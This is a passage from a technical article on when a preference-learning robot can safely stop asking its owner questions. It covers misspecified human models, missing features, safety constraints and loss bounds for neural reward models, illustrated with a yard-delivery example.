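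Among Lu's reliable methods, the one that needed the fewest labels used 12 on average, because it started with information about which questions would decide every case. The loss bound similarly reduces the number of demonstrations needed by assuming a set of features, a prior and a value of β. If those assumptions are wrong, the bound can be wrong too, and a few held-out demonstrations may reveal the error.

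Suppose the robot assumes β = 1 and is nearly certain that the short route is better by 5 steps. It should then expect the owner to take the long route in fewer than 1% of deliveries. If she takes it in two out of ten held-out deliveries, the robot's model of her is probably wrong, because this would happen by chance only about once in 500 times. The robot should then keep asking, however low its bound is.

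## How a policy that passed can still be unsafe

At α = 0.95, the robot can stop asking when it calculates a 5% chance of a loss above the threshold. It calculates that chance from its model, which includes its prior, its features, its map of the yard and its assumptions about how she chooses. If the model is wrong, the real chance could be much higher. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong in a way that lets a bad route pass. The chance of a loss above the threshold could then be as high as 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Raising α to 0.999 would only lower that to about 10.1%, and drawing more samples wouldn't help.

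Wilson's tests of Bayesian optimization suggest how much a wrong model can matter. In the tests described earlier, the program was given the general properties of the functions it was searching, such as their smoothness. In other tests it had to estimate these properties from its own results, as it would in practice. With the same 95% target, the success rate on one set of four-dimensional problems fell from 99% to 88%. On a standard six-dimensional test function, it was 64%.

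The stopping rule was only partly responsible for the 64% success rate. In a third of the runs, the estimated model was smoother than the true function, and the search settled on a value of −3.20, which missed the minimum of −3.32 by slightly more than the permitted 0.1. Even a rule with access to the true function would have succeeded in only 67% of runs. The median search stopped after 40 tests, and a user would have had no warning that anything was wrong. On five other problems the success rate was 99% or 100%, so estimating the model doesn't always do harm, although Wilson suspects that two of the five were easy.

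### One mistaken answer

The assumption most likely to be wrong is probably β, because most designers simply pick a value. Suppose the owner's w is 9, so the long route is better by 3 steps, and her true β is 0.5. She then takes the short route by mistake 18% of the time. The robot watches her once, and this happens to be one of those times. If every w from 0 to 20 was equally likely beforehand, the robot's conclusion depends on the β it assumes:

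| Assumed β | Chance that the short route is right | 0.95-VaR of the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 9.9 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 77% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.05 |
| 5 | 98% | 0 |

With a threshold of 2, a robot that assumes a β of 1 or 5 stops asking at once and loses 3 steps on every delivery, while a robot that assumes the correct β keeps asking.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A robot that assumes β = 5 expects an owner with a w of 9 to make this mistake about once in three million choices, so after seeing it, the robot practically rules out 9, the true value.

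A second observation may not correct the error. Suppose the owner takes the long route next time, contradicting her first choice. The robot that assumes β = 5 thinks she hardly ever makes a mistake that matters, so it concludes that the routes are almost equally good and puts the 0.95-VaR of either one at 0.6, which still passes. With the correct β, the same two choices give a VaR of at least 4.5.

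From choices between the same two routes, the robot can only learn the product β × (w − 6), which is 1.5 here. That could mean a β of 0.5 and a difference of 3 steps, or a β of 5 and a difference of 0.3 steps. To tell these apart, the robot needs her to choose between routes whose difference it already knows, such as two dry routes of 13 and 16 steps. She would pick the longer one 18% of the time at β = 0.5 and practically never at β = 5, so one mistake in 20 such questions would be enough to reject a β of 5.

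Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in much the same way, by asking people to pursue a reward function that the robot already has. Twenty answers per simulated person were enough to make later reward learning nearly as good as with the true β. They also tested seven real people in a grid world where slippery controls made demonstrations hard to give. Learning from the demonstrations worked better with the estimated β than with the default value of 1. The estimate made little difference for comparisons between trajectories, which people answered almost perfectly. So the same person may need a different β for each kind of question.

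### How much noise a bound can take

Brown and Niekum tested how a wrong β affects the loss bound. Their simulated demonstrator chose one of four directions at random 20% of the time, so at most 15% of its moves were mistakes. When they set β above 1 and no higher than 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the feature-count bound. At β = 50, the bounds were often lower than the true loss. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations, a range that includes 50.

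The range from 1 to 10 doesn't apply in general, because β depends on the unit of reward. If w is 9, Brown and Niekum's L1 normalization divides every loss in the yard by 10, so a β of 0.5 per step is equivalent to 5 after rescaling.

Trinh and colleagues varied the share of suboptimal demonstrations instead. The rate of false stops stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and overall accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were. In their user study, 14% of demonstrations were suboptimal in the grid world and 8% in the driving task. Those figures are encouraging, but they are averages, and some people may well have been above 20%. The robot also asked for about the same number of demonstrations however many were suboptimal, so it gathered little extra data to offset the bad ones.

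Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when there is no good estimate of β. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) found that this was slightly better on average than guessing high, and that with a single demonstration, the best results came from assuming a β below the true one. But they measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action, not whether a loss bound held. A low β is the cautious choice, but it usually makes the bound looser, so the owner has to answer more questions.

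However, a low β isn't always cautious. Suppose the owner's w is 5.8, she never makes mistakes, and the robot has watched her take the short route 40 times. If the robot assumes β = 1, it expects an owner with w = 5.8 to take the long route nearly half the time. Because she took the short route every time, it becomes about 97% sure that w is below 3. In the neighbouring yard, where the dry route takes only 13 steps, the robot then calculates a 0.95-VaR of 0 for the short route, but the true loss is 2.8. If it had known that she never makes mistakes, it would have concluded only that w is at most 6.

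This example also contradicts one of Ghosal and colleagues' arguments for guessing a low β. They argue that if the person is optimal, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. Here a w of 0 fits her choices better than 5.8 does. Guessing low is sensible when the robot has only a few answers, but it should estimate β when it has many consistent ones.

### Mistakes that all point the same way

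Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, but systematic ones don't. Suppose mould that appears a week later accounts for 5 of the 9 steps' worth of harm from a wet parcel. The owner never thinks of the mould when she is standing in the yard, so she behaves exactly like a careful person with a w of 4 and always takes the short route. The robot becomes certain that it should do the same, and loses 3 steps on every delivery. Her answers are consistent, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the mistake.

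*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that the harm from treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational is much larger than the differences the biases make when the robot knows about them. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. A robot that assumes they considered both concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

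In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, adjusting β improved learning from short-sighted people and from people who gave too much weight to the most intense part of an experience. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. The β that best fitted them changed from one reward function to the next, and when the optimism was strong, no reward function explained their behaviour well.

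Researchers disagree about how much damage a slightly wrong model of the person can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, a person can differ from the robot's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the robot to infer very wrong reward weights. This only happens if the person deviates from the model at exactly the actions the robot observed, which is unlikely. They also prove that if the probabilities of people's actions depend on the reward weights in a sufficiently regular way, the expected squared error in the inferred weights is at most proportional to the average mismatch between the model and the person.

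The experiments support the good result. They used several simulated biases and demonstrations from ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game and tended to misjudge gravity. As the model of the person got better, so did the estimate of the reward. But the robot had to learn only one number in each task, such as the position of the landing pad, and the estimate can go wrong in more ways when many weights are unknown.

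Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward function. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide. They also reject distance between weights as a measure, because two reward functions with similar weights can rank policies in opposite orders. Instead, they compare how reward functions rank policies. This is closer to what an owner cares about, but still stricter than she needs, since she will use only one policy. Neither analysis gives the amount she should add to her bound.

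More data of the same kind can't solve the problem either, because no choice between the two routes distinguishes a forgetful owner with a w of 9 from a careful one with a w of 4. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann. If a program learns the reward and the person's biases together from one stream of behaviour, and favours simple explanations, some simple but wrong explanations will always be available to it.

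The robot therefore needs information from outside her choices. Somebody could show her a parcel a week after it got wet and ask how many extra steps she would accept to avoid that. Two papers from 2026 use such information by changing β for particular answers or features:

- *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives less weight to comparisons that probably reflect a bias. This works only if somebody can tell which comparisons those are.
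- *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature. If the person seems to have overlooked a feature in her first demonstrations, the robot assumes a low β for it there and asks for extra demonstrations that draw her attention to it. The paper tunes the low and high values on simulated feedback, so they may not suit a real person.

The robot can also be wrong about which options she had. If a parked van blocked the long route, her taking the short one is no evidence about w. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this kind of error can be catastrophic.

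### A concern the robot has no feature for

Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the person use the same features. Suppose instead that the short route passes under a window where a baby sleeps. The owner minds the noise as much as 8 extra steps, and her w is 3. The short route's real penalty is 10 + 3 + 8 = 21, so she takes the long one. The robot's features include only steps and wetness, so it infers that w is above 6, takes the long route as well, and calculates a bound of 0.

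The robot behaves correctly, but for the wrong reason. When the owner covers the patch with a rubber mat, the robot switches to the short route, which now has a real penalty of 18, compared with 16 for the route it was taking. It loses 2 steps' worth on every delivery and wakes the baby. More demonstrations before the mat arrived wouldn't have helped, because the true reward function, which penalises noise, had zero probability in the robot's prior, and no amount of evidence could have raised it.

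A missing feature is easier to notice when it varies. If the baby sleeps there only on weekdays, the owner takes the long route on those days and the short one at weekends. A robot that estimates β along with the reward can treat this apparent inconsistency as a warning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a perfect demonstration in which a person keeps a cup away from their body, but the robot has no feature for that concern. The robot's posterior spreads over all the reward weights in its model, and the most probable values of β are low.

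In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), if the estimated β is below a set level, the robot stops adjusting its weights and starts learning a new feature from the person. A low β can also mean that the person was careless, so the robot should ask her whether she made a mistake or a feature is missing. A high β doesn't prove that no feature is missing, because a baby who slept in the same place every day would never have brought β below the set level.

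A robot with a fixed β gets no such warning. If it assumes β = 5 and sees five long trips and two short ones a week, it infers that w is about 6.2 and that the choice of route hardly matters. In fact, the long route loses 3 steps' worth on every weekend delivery, and the short one loses 5 on every weekday delivery.

### When the yard is not the one in the model

The bound also depends on what the robot expects its actions to do. Suppose it has established that w is at most 6 and takes the short route with a bound of 0. In winter the patch freezes, and the robot has a 20% chance of slipping, and recovering takes 10 extra steps. The short route now takes 12 steps on average, so the break-even point for w falls from 6 to 4. An owner with a w of 5.8 loses an average of 1.8 steps per delivery. The robot's information about w is still correct, but recalculating with the right chance of slipping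 would have given a bound of 2.

Sometimes the learned reward is valid only for the old conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for potential shaping when the reward depends only on the state and the action. The shaping term then contains an average over the possible next states, calculated with the old probabilities. When those probabilities change, a reward function that explained the person's behaviour perfectly can lead to the wrong policy. Hong and colleagues say they can't bound the loss in a new environment without knowing what it is, because some environments amplify small errors in the reward.

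The owner may also be wrong about the yard. If she takes the short route because she thinks the patch has dried up, the robot will underestimate w. Hong and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far such false beliefs can change a person's behaviour. The bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it a hundred times larger. Mistaken beliefs may therefore matter most in long tasks.

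A change in starting states can be just as harmful. If repairs to the front gate send one delivery in five through the side gate, where the robot loses 14 steps, its average loss rises from 0.14 steps to 2.8.

These changes are fairly easy to detect. The robot can record where each trip starts and how many steps it takes, then compare the records with its model. If the records don't match the model, the robot should recalculate the bound before making more deliveries. It may not need to ask the owner anything.

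### When the owner changes her mind

Brown and Niekum assume one fixed reward function and a demonstrator whose policy doesn't change. But if the owner starts sending electronics instead of garden tools, and her w rises from 5.8 to 15, the short route then loses 9 steps on every delivery.

Even if the robot keeps watching her, it will be slow to detect that her reward function has changed. If it has seen 40 short trips and assumes that the function never changes, it needs to see 40 long ones before its most probable value of w rises even to 6. Until then, it treats many of her new choices as mistakes. The warning sign is that her recent answers agree with each other but not with her old ones.

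The robot could give old answers less weight and repeat a few important questions every few months. If it knows what is in each parcel, it can instead learn a separate w for electronics. The owner should also recheck the threshold, because she may care more or less about an extra step than she did when she set it.

### Checks before use

Before the robot starts work, it should repeat the questions that mattered most to its decision, preferably on another day and in different words. If the owner with a w of 9 took the short route by mistake the first time, she has an 82% chance of taking the long one next time. The robot should use such contradictions to reconsider β, because simply adding them to its data may lead it to conclude that the routes are nearly equally good.

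The robot should also recompute the bound for several values of β and stop only if the bound passes for every value consistent with the evidence. In the table above, the bound passes a threshold of 2 at β = 1 and β = 5 but not at β = 0.5, so the robot should ask some questions with a known difference before it decides.

The next check is to widen the prior, for example by letting w go up to 200 instead of 20. After the single short trip, this leaves the VaR at 3.6 if β is 0.5, but raises it from 9.9 to 12.9 if β is 0.2. In the second case, the bound depends partly on the chosen upper limit for w, not only on the owner's behaviour. Wilson also recommends cautious priors and averaging over the model's uncertain settings instead of picking the best-fitting ones. For a robot, this averaging would mean putting a probability distribution on β.

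All of these checks rely on the robot's features, so the robot also needs a test that doesn't use its reward model. The owner decides beforehand what counts as a failure, such as a parcel she would refuse to accept, and somebody inspects the results of a fixed number of trial deliveries. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent trials would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So 299 trials without a failure exclude a rate above 1% at 95% confidence. If the plan allows one failure, excluding that rate takes 473 trials. If somebody changes the policy after a failure, the count has to start again.

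A test like this can reveal a wrong β, a missing feature or a mistake in the map that nobody anticipated, if the error causes visible failures often enough. But a failure rate just under 1% would still mean almost ten failures in a thousand deliveries, and a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance per delivery would have a 74% chance of not occurring in 299 trials.

The trials also have to resemble the robot's later deliveries. If they all take place in one dry week, they don't test how the robot handles the wet patch. They test one robot with one owner, whose w is the same every time, so they can't show how often the stopping rule fails for other people. Testing that would take 299 owners. And if the owner who forgets about mould inspects the parcels herself on the day they arrive, the robot could pass all 299 trials while losing 3 steps on every one. To catch this, somebody else should open a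 few of the parcels a week later.

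## When some outcomes must never happen

Under a loss limit, gains in one place can make up for harm in another. Suppose the owner adds a rule that the robot must never cross the wet patch when people are near, because it could skid into them. The owner could encode this rule as a penalty of 20 steps for breaking it. If w is 3, the short route then has a total penalty of 33 when people are near, so the robot takes the long one. Now suppose a van blocks the long route, and the only dry way round takes 40 steps. Crossing next to people is then better by 7 steps, so a robot with a threshold of 1 would accept the forbidden route, which has a loss of 0, and reject the permitted one.

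A larger penalty doesn't rule the outcome out. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 steps, and on one crossing in 1,000 there is somebody the robot can't see. The expected penalty is then one step, which brings the short route's average total to 14 steps, still fewer than the long route's 16. A penalty of a million steps would keep the robot off the patch, but it could also make any loss normalised by the gap to random behaviour look tiny, because a random policy would sometimes cross near people.

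*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in a driving simulator. The researchers expressed rules such as "don't get too close to other cars" first as a penalty and then as a fixed limit. When three vehicles blocked the road, the car with the penalty tried to drive between them to keep up its speed, while the car with the limit stopped. When the task changed to pulling over, the same penalty was so strong that the car never did. The limit worked in every scenario without adjustment.

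A policy can be safe but nearly useless, as when a delivery robot avoids collisions by never leaving its shed. Wachi and Sui (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the safest policy is often extremely conservative, such as staying in one place.

### Two conditions for stopping

The alternative is to measure harm separately from return and give it a limit of its own, called a constraint. The robot looks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep the harm within the limit. It can stop learning when one policy meets two conditions:

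1. Even the highest plausible estimate of its harm is within the limit.
2. No policy that might still turn out to be safe could have a return more than ε higher.

The second condition compares the policy only with others that might be allowed. On the day of the van, the short route is forbidden, so the 40-step detour has a loss of 0 by this standard.

The test is simplest when the robot already knows the return of every option and has to learn only which ones are safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer looking for the cookie with the fewest calories that at least 95% of customers will like. Calories are easy to calculate, but customer trials are expensive. Once a recipe passes, the manufacturer no longer needs to test any recipe with more calories. The search ends when no remaining recipe could be both acceptable and lower in calories.

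Even so, their driving task took about 100,000 yes-or-no answers about whether a way of driving was acceptable. Narrower confidence intervals, which they tuned by hand, cut this to about 1,000. The method still found the right answer in all of these tests, but the proof no longer applied.

### Finding the best safe option

Often the robot has to learn both the value and the harm. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for this called BESIDE. At each step it tries one option and receives noisy readings of its value and harm, with a separate reading for each kind of harm if there are several. Value and harm are both weighted sums of an option's features, with unknown weights, so trying one option also gives information about others.

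BESIDE estimates two quantities for each option:

safety gap = limit − harm

value gap = value of the best safe option − value of this option

An option is unsafe if its safety gap is negative. It must also be unsafe if its value gap is negative, because it is then better than the best safe option.

The algorithm works in rounds, each with a tolerance half as large as the last:

1. Decide how to divide the samples among the options, so that the safety gaps become accurate enough for this round. Options that are clearly safe, clearly unsafe or clearly worse than a safe one need less accuracy.
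2. Take the samples, estimate the safety gaps, and list the options that now count as safe.
3. Take more samples to compare the value of every option with the best one on the list.
4. If the tolerance has reached ε, make a final comparison of values and return the best option on the list. Otherwise start the next round.

To reject an option, the algorithm has to show either that it is unsafe or that it is worse than a safe one, whichever is easier. Camilleri and colleagues illustrate this with three options like these (the numbers are ours):

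| Option | Value gap | Safety gap | Easiest thing to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | it is safe |
| B | 0.01 | −0.5 | it is unsafe |
| C | 0.5 | −0.01 | it is worse than A |

The number of samples needed grows as 1 divided by the square of the relevant gap. In these units, each row takes about 4, or 12 in total. An algorithm that first checked whether every option was safe would need 10,000 for option C alone. The saving was smaller in the experiments. With 100 options, a method that determined safety first needed up to about twice as many samples as BESIDE.

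### When the best option is close to the limit

There is no such shortcut for the best option, because the algorithm has to show that this option is safe. Camilleri and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows as 1 divided by the square of the option's distance from the limit. Lindner and colleagues prove a similar formula. For a single option with noise of standard deviation 1 and α = 0.95, it gives a minimum average of 420 samples at a distance of 0.1, 1,700 at 0.05, and 42,000 at 0.01.

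BESIDE avoids an endless search by accepting a small error. With probability α, the option it returns has a value within ε of the best safe option's and a harm no more than ε above the limit. The returned option may therefore be slightly unsafe, which matters a lot when an outcome must never happen. The owner can correct for this by subtracting ε from the limit she gives the algorithm. She may then miss the best option if its harm falls within that margin, but the added safety is usually worth that risk.

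The owner also has to express "never" as a number, because no finite set of noisy readings can prove a chance is exactly zero. If her real limit is one crossing near people in 1,000, and ε is 0.0005, she should enter a limit of 0.0005. If the robot can reliably see who is near, removing the option of crossing at those times is much better than estimating how often it crosses then.

### Stopping when more safe ground would not help

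BESIDE may try unsafe options while it is learning. That is acceptable in a simulation, or when trying an option means asking the owner about it, but not when the robot has to drive towards people to find out how far it skids.

Wachi and Sui require the robot to stay safe while it learns. In one example, a Mars rover must avoid slopes steeper than 25 degrees. It starts in an area known to be safe and assumes that the ground changes gradually, so measurements in one place help predict the ground nearby. From its measurements, the rover builds two maps. The pessimistic map contains the places that are safe with high probability and that the rover can reach and return from. The optimistic map contains every place that might still turn out to be safe.

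Earlier methods kept exploring until they had measured safety precisely everywhere along the edge of the safe area. Wachi and Sui add a test called ES², for "early stopping of exploration of safety":

1. Plan the best behaviour on the optimistic map. Use the highest plausible reward for places outside the pessimistic map and the lowest plausible reward for places inside it.
2. Check whether this plan ever leads from a place on the pessimistic map to one outside it.
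3. If it never does, stop exploring safety and use the remaining time to collect rewards.

The plan uses the most favorable assumptions about unproven ground. If the rover would still stay on proven ground, proving more ground safe would not improve its policy.

In a simulation with real Mars terrain, the rover with ES² earned 78% of the reward of a rover that knew the terrain and rewards in advance. Without ES² it earned 49%. A variant that accounts for how likely each place is to be safe earned 81%, but there is no proof that its final policy is close to the best. None of the rovers took an unsafe action. The proof for ES² allows a larger shortfall from the best policy when the rover stops after fewer steps.

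*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends safe exploration to continuous movement, but goes back to exploring for a fixed number of episodes. It proves that with enough episodes, the policy is within ε of the best one the robot can reach by gradually expanding its initial set of safe policies. The number of episodes the proof requires grows at least as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more. In practice, somebody has to pick the number beforehand.

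ACTSAFE also limits the average harm. A limit of 0.01 forbidden crossings per delivery, on average, would allow ten crossings in a thousand deliveries. In tests with camera images, ACTSAFE broke its limits much less than rival methods, but only after 200,000 steps of practice in which safety didn't count.

### Both tests in the yard

Suppose the robot can measure how far away people are before it chooses a route, but doesn't know what its owner means by "near". She has told it that 2 metres is near and 20 metres is not. On 10% of deliveries, the closest person is between those distances. The robot also knows that w is at most 6, so the short route is best whenever the rule allows it.

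The robot could take the long route whenever anyone is within 20 metres. This certainly obeys the rule, and it wastes at most 6 steps on a tenth of deliveries, or at most 0.6 steps per delivery on average. With an ε of 1, the two-condition test lets the robot stop asking without learning what "near" means.

ES² has no such allowance for small gains. The most optimistic plan crosses the patch when somebody is 10 metres away, so the robot keeps asking. Wachi and Sui also keep the older precision test, so the questions eventually end. The table adds two more cases and a robot that has only a loss limit and ignores the rule.

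| What the robot knows | Loss limit only | Two conditions, ε = 1 | ES² |
|---|---|---|---|
| w at most 6, unclear distance on 10% of trips | stops, crosses near people | stops, keeps 20 m away | keeps asking |
| w at most 6, unclear distance on 30% of trips | stops, crosses near people | keeps asking | keeps asking |
| w at least 7 | stops, takes long route | stops, takes long route | stops, takes long route |

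In the second row, playing safe could waste 1.8 steps per delivery. If the unclear distances are equally common, asking "is 11 metres near?" halves this to 0.9 whatever she answers, and the robot can stop asking. In the last row, the robot has no reason to cross the patch, so the meaning of "near" correctly has no effect on either test for safety.

The two-condition test suits this owner better because she can say how many steps she would give up to avoid a question. ES² makes more sense when nobody has set such an allowance.

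### When no safe policy exists

Sometimes every way of doing the job breaks a rule. If the van blocks every dry route and people stay near the patch all day, the robot should report that it can't deliver the parcel. Otherwise it might keep asking questions that can't help, or commit the least bad violation.

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh study a robot that doesn't know which side effects its user will accept. It may not change anything, such as a clean carpet or a closed door, without the user's permission. It only needs to ask about things that the best policy for some possible set of answers would change. The robot already has a safe policy, and it chooses a group of questions by minimax regret to find a better one.

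Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, start without a safe policy. They require the robot to reach its goal, since otherwise standing still would count as success. The robot stops asking in one of two cases:

- The user has permitted every side effect of at least one policy that reaches the goal.
- Every policy that reaches the goal has at least one side effect that the user has forbidden.

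Their main example can be adapted to the yard. To reach the greenhouse, the robot has to open a gate and then drive over either the lawn or a flower bed. It estimates a 50% chance that it may open the gate, a 60% chance that it may drive over the lawn, and a 60% chance that it may drive over the flower bed. Asking about the gate first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. Starting with the lawn, because permission is more likely there, takes an average of 2.24 questions.

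If the chances were 90% for the gate and 10% for each of the others, the robot would need fewer questions on average if it tried to prove that the job is impossible. Asking about the lawn and the flower bed first takes an average of 2.09 questions, compared with 2.71 when starting with the gate. In simulations with up to 14 carpets, a rule that weighed both possible endings asked almost as few questions as the best possible strategy, which needed about 41 seconds of computation per question.

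Either verdict can be wrong if the robot's model is incomplete. If the robot doesn't know about a path behind the greenhouse, it may report that a possible delivery is impossible, which the owner can easily correct. If it has no feature for the baby asleep by the window, it will never ask the owner about noise, and it may count a policy as safe that she would have forbidden.

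## Using the rule with neural reward models and comparisons

So far the delivery robot has described the yard with a few features, and one unknown number, w, has represented its owner's wishes. Suppose it instead has a camera and a neural network that assigns a reward to each image along the way. The unknown w becomes thousands of network weights, none of which means anything to the owner. She can still watch recordings of two deliveries and say which one she prefers.

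The usual likelihood for such an answer is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B)))

R(A) is the total reward the network gives to recording A. For the robot's two routes, this is the same formula as before, but comparisons take less computation. The softmax for single actions needs the expected return of behaving optimally after each action, so the robot has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers. With comparisons, it only adds up the rewards along two recordings.

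The probability depends only on β times the difference between the two totals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that comparisons therefore can't reveal a constant added to all the totals. Without that constant, we can't state the loss as a percentage of the best return. Comparisons can't determine the scale of the totals either, just as the robot could learn only the product of β and the difference between two routes.

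Many reward models leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. A loss of 0.4 then means that people would prefer the better outcome about 60% of the time, and a loss of 1 means they would prefer it about 73% of the time. But this measures how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much they care. For example, nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, but many readers would miss a wrong drug dose, even though it matters more.

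### What the bound needs

The value-at-risk calculation stays the same. For each check, the learner needs:

1. a sample of reward functions from the posterior over the network's weights;
2. a near-optimal policy for each sampled reward function;
3. estimates of how much the learner's own policy loses to each of those policies, in situations like the ones it will meet in use.

The second item, drawing reward functions, takes the most computing. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) learned rewards for Atari games from comparisons, and drew 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than 10 hours of training on a graphics processor to draw one, because it has to find a good policy for every reward function it considers.

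Bounding policy loss brings back the need to train a policy for each sample. At 10 hours per policy, the minimum of 59 samples for α = 0.95 would take 590 hours, or nearly 25 days, for a single check. Newer hardware and parallel training would shorten this, but a learner that checks after every answer would still spend almost all its time training policies only for these checks.

### Why a weak search stops too early

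Training each of these policies less saves time, but it can make the computed loss too low. Suppose that under one sampled reward function the best possible return is 100, a short training run finds a policy with a return of 92, and the learner's own policy has a return of 90. The true loss is 10, but the computed loss is 2, so with a threshold of 5 the learner stops when it should continue. The same thing happened in the yard when the search missed the third route. The remedy there was to add e, the most by which the search can fall short of the best return, to the computed loss.

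For most neural policies, nobody knows e. A negative computed loss is a clear warning, since it means the learner's own policy beats the supposedly best one, but a positive loss doesn't show that the search was good. If the same training program produced all the policies, they may all have missed the same route, and the computed loss can be close to zero under every sampled reward.

A calculation that takes less compute can at least rule out stopping. The learner keeps every policy it has trained and compares its current policy with all of them under each sampled reward. Apart from errors in estimating the returns, the resulting figure is never too high, so if it is above ε, the learner can ask the next question without training anything. It needs the compute-intensive search only when the figure falls below ε.

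### A posterior over the last layer

Brown, Coleman and colleagues made sampling fast by training a network on recorded games, partly with tasks that need no human answers, such as predicting which action the player took. They then froze every layer except the last. The reward is then w·φ(s), where φ(s) contains 64 features that the network computes from the screen and w contains their unknown weights. The program adds up the features of each recording once, so checking a new w takes only a few multiplications.

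Their bound is a 5% quantile of a policy's return, so it has the same weakness as maximin's guaranteed return. The table shows the bound for three policies in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The program first learned from 12 ranked games, then from two more, one played by each of the last two policies in the table.

| Policy | True score | Average predicted return, 12 games | Bound, 12 games | Bound, 14 games |
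|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained on the true score | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Best for the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

After 12 games, the bound put the best policy last, behind one that never plays. The highest score in those games was 32, so the program had no data on what happens when a player reaches the upper bricks. Two more rankings corrected the order.

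Under a loss rule, the learner would have asked for them. Under the posterior from 12 games, the partly trained policy has the highest bound on its return, but its average predicted return is 84 below that of the best policy, so its average loss must be at least 84. The policy looks like the safe choice by its return bound, but the learner might be giving up a great deal of return by choosing it and should ask about that loss.

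The frozen features are the main risk. If the first stage of training discarded something the person cares about, no value of w can recover it, and the bound won't reflect the omission, just as in the sleeping baby example. The number of features is also a problem. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for a LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters, 64 times as many as in the Atari experiments.

### Ensembles and subspaces

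An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same answers. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original version of RLHF used an ensemble to choose its queries, picking the comparisons on which the networks disagreed most. A few networks are enough for this, and five is a common number.

An ensemble of five networks is far too small for a loss bound. Even if the networks were independent draws from the posterior, the largest of their five losses would have only a 23% chance of reaching the 0.95-VaR. They usually aren't independent draws, because training pushes every network towards the best fit. Their predictions can also agree in a situation that none of them has learned anything about.

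*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* offers a compromise between modelling uncertainty in only the last layer and modelling it in the whole network. The method trains the network briefly on a few initial answers and records how the weights move. It uses this path to choose 200 directions in which the weights may vary, and keeps a Gaussian distribution over positions along them. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking something from noisy measurements, updates the distribution without retraining on the old answers. The program can then sample as many networks as it needs from the distribution.

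The paper tests this on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen. The main experiments use computer-generated answers and small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each run ends after 60 queries, whatever the remaining loss. The method predicts answers at least as well as the alternatives, and runs about five times as fast as an ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as MCMC on the last layer.

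These results settle only the first item on the list for a stopping rule. The paper measures how well the networks predict new answers, but a loss bound depends on rare reward functions that may hardly affect those predictions. Policies trained on the learned rewards did about equally well with every active method, so better predictions didn't noticeably improve behaviour. A single bell-shaped distribution can also miss a second, quite different explanation of the answers. None of the methods predicted well when the answers came from a crowd of real people, whose preferences differed. The paper leaves open whether the approach would work for reward models the size of a large language model.

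### Guarantees for a number of queries

Other work proves in advance how many comparisons are enough. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies rewards that are linear in d known features. In each round, the algorithm draws a random reward function, with more spread where the person's answers so far leave more doubt. It then trains a policy for this reward and asks the person to compare a recording of the new policy with one of the previous policy. The random draws make the learner try different kinds of behaviour.

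The final policy's loss is at most ε with high probability after a number of rounds that grows as κd³/ε², ignoring logarithms. The factor κ depends on how one-sided a comparison can be. It is about 150 if two recordings can differ in reward by 5, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. With d = 64, κ = 150 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 4 billion comparisons, ignoring constant factors. Like the earlier proofs, this one is not useful for predicting how long one person will spend answering.

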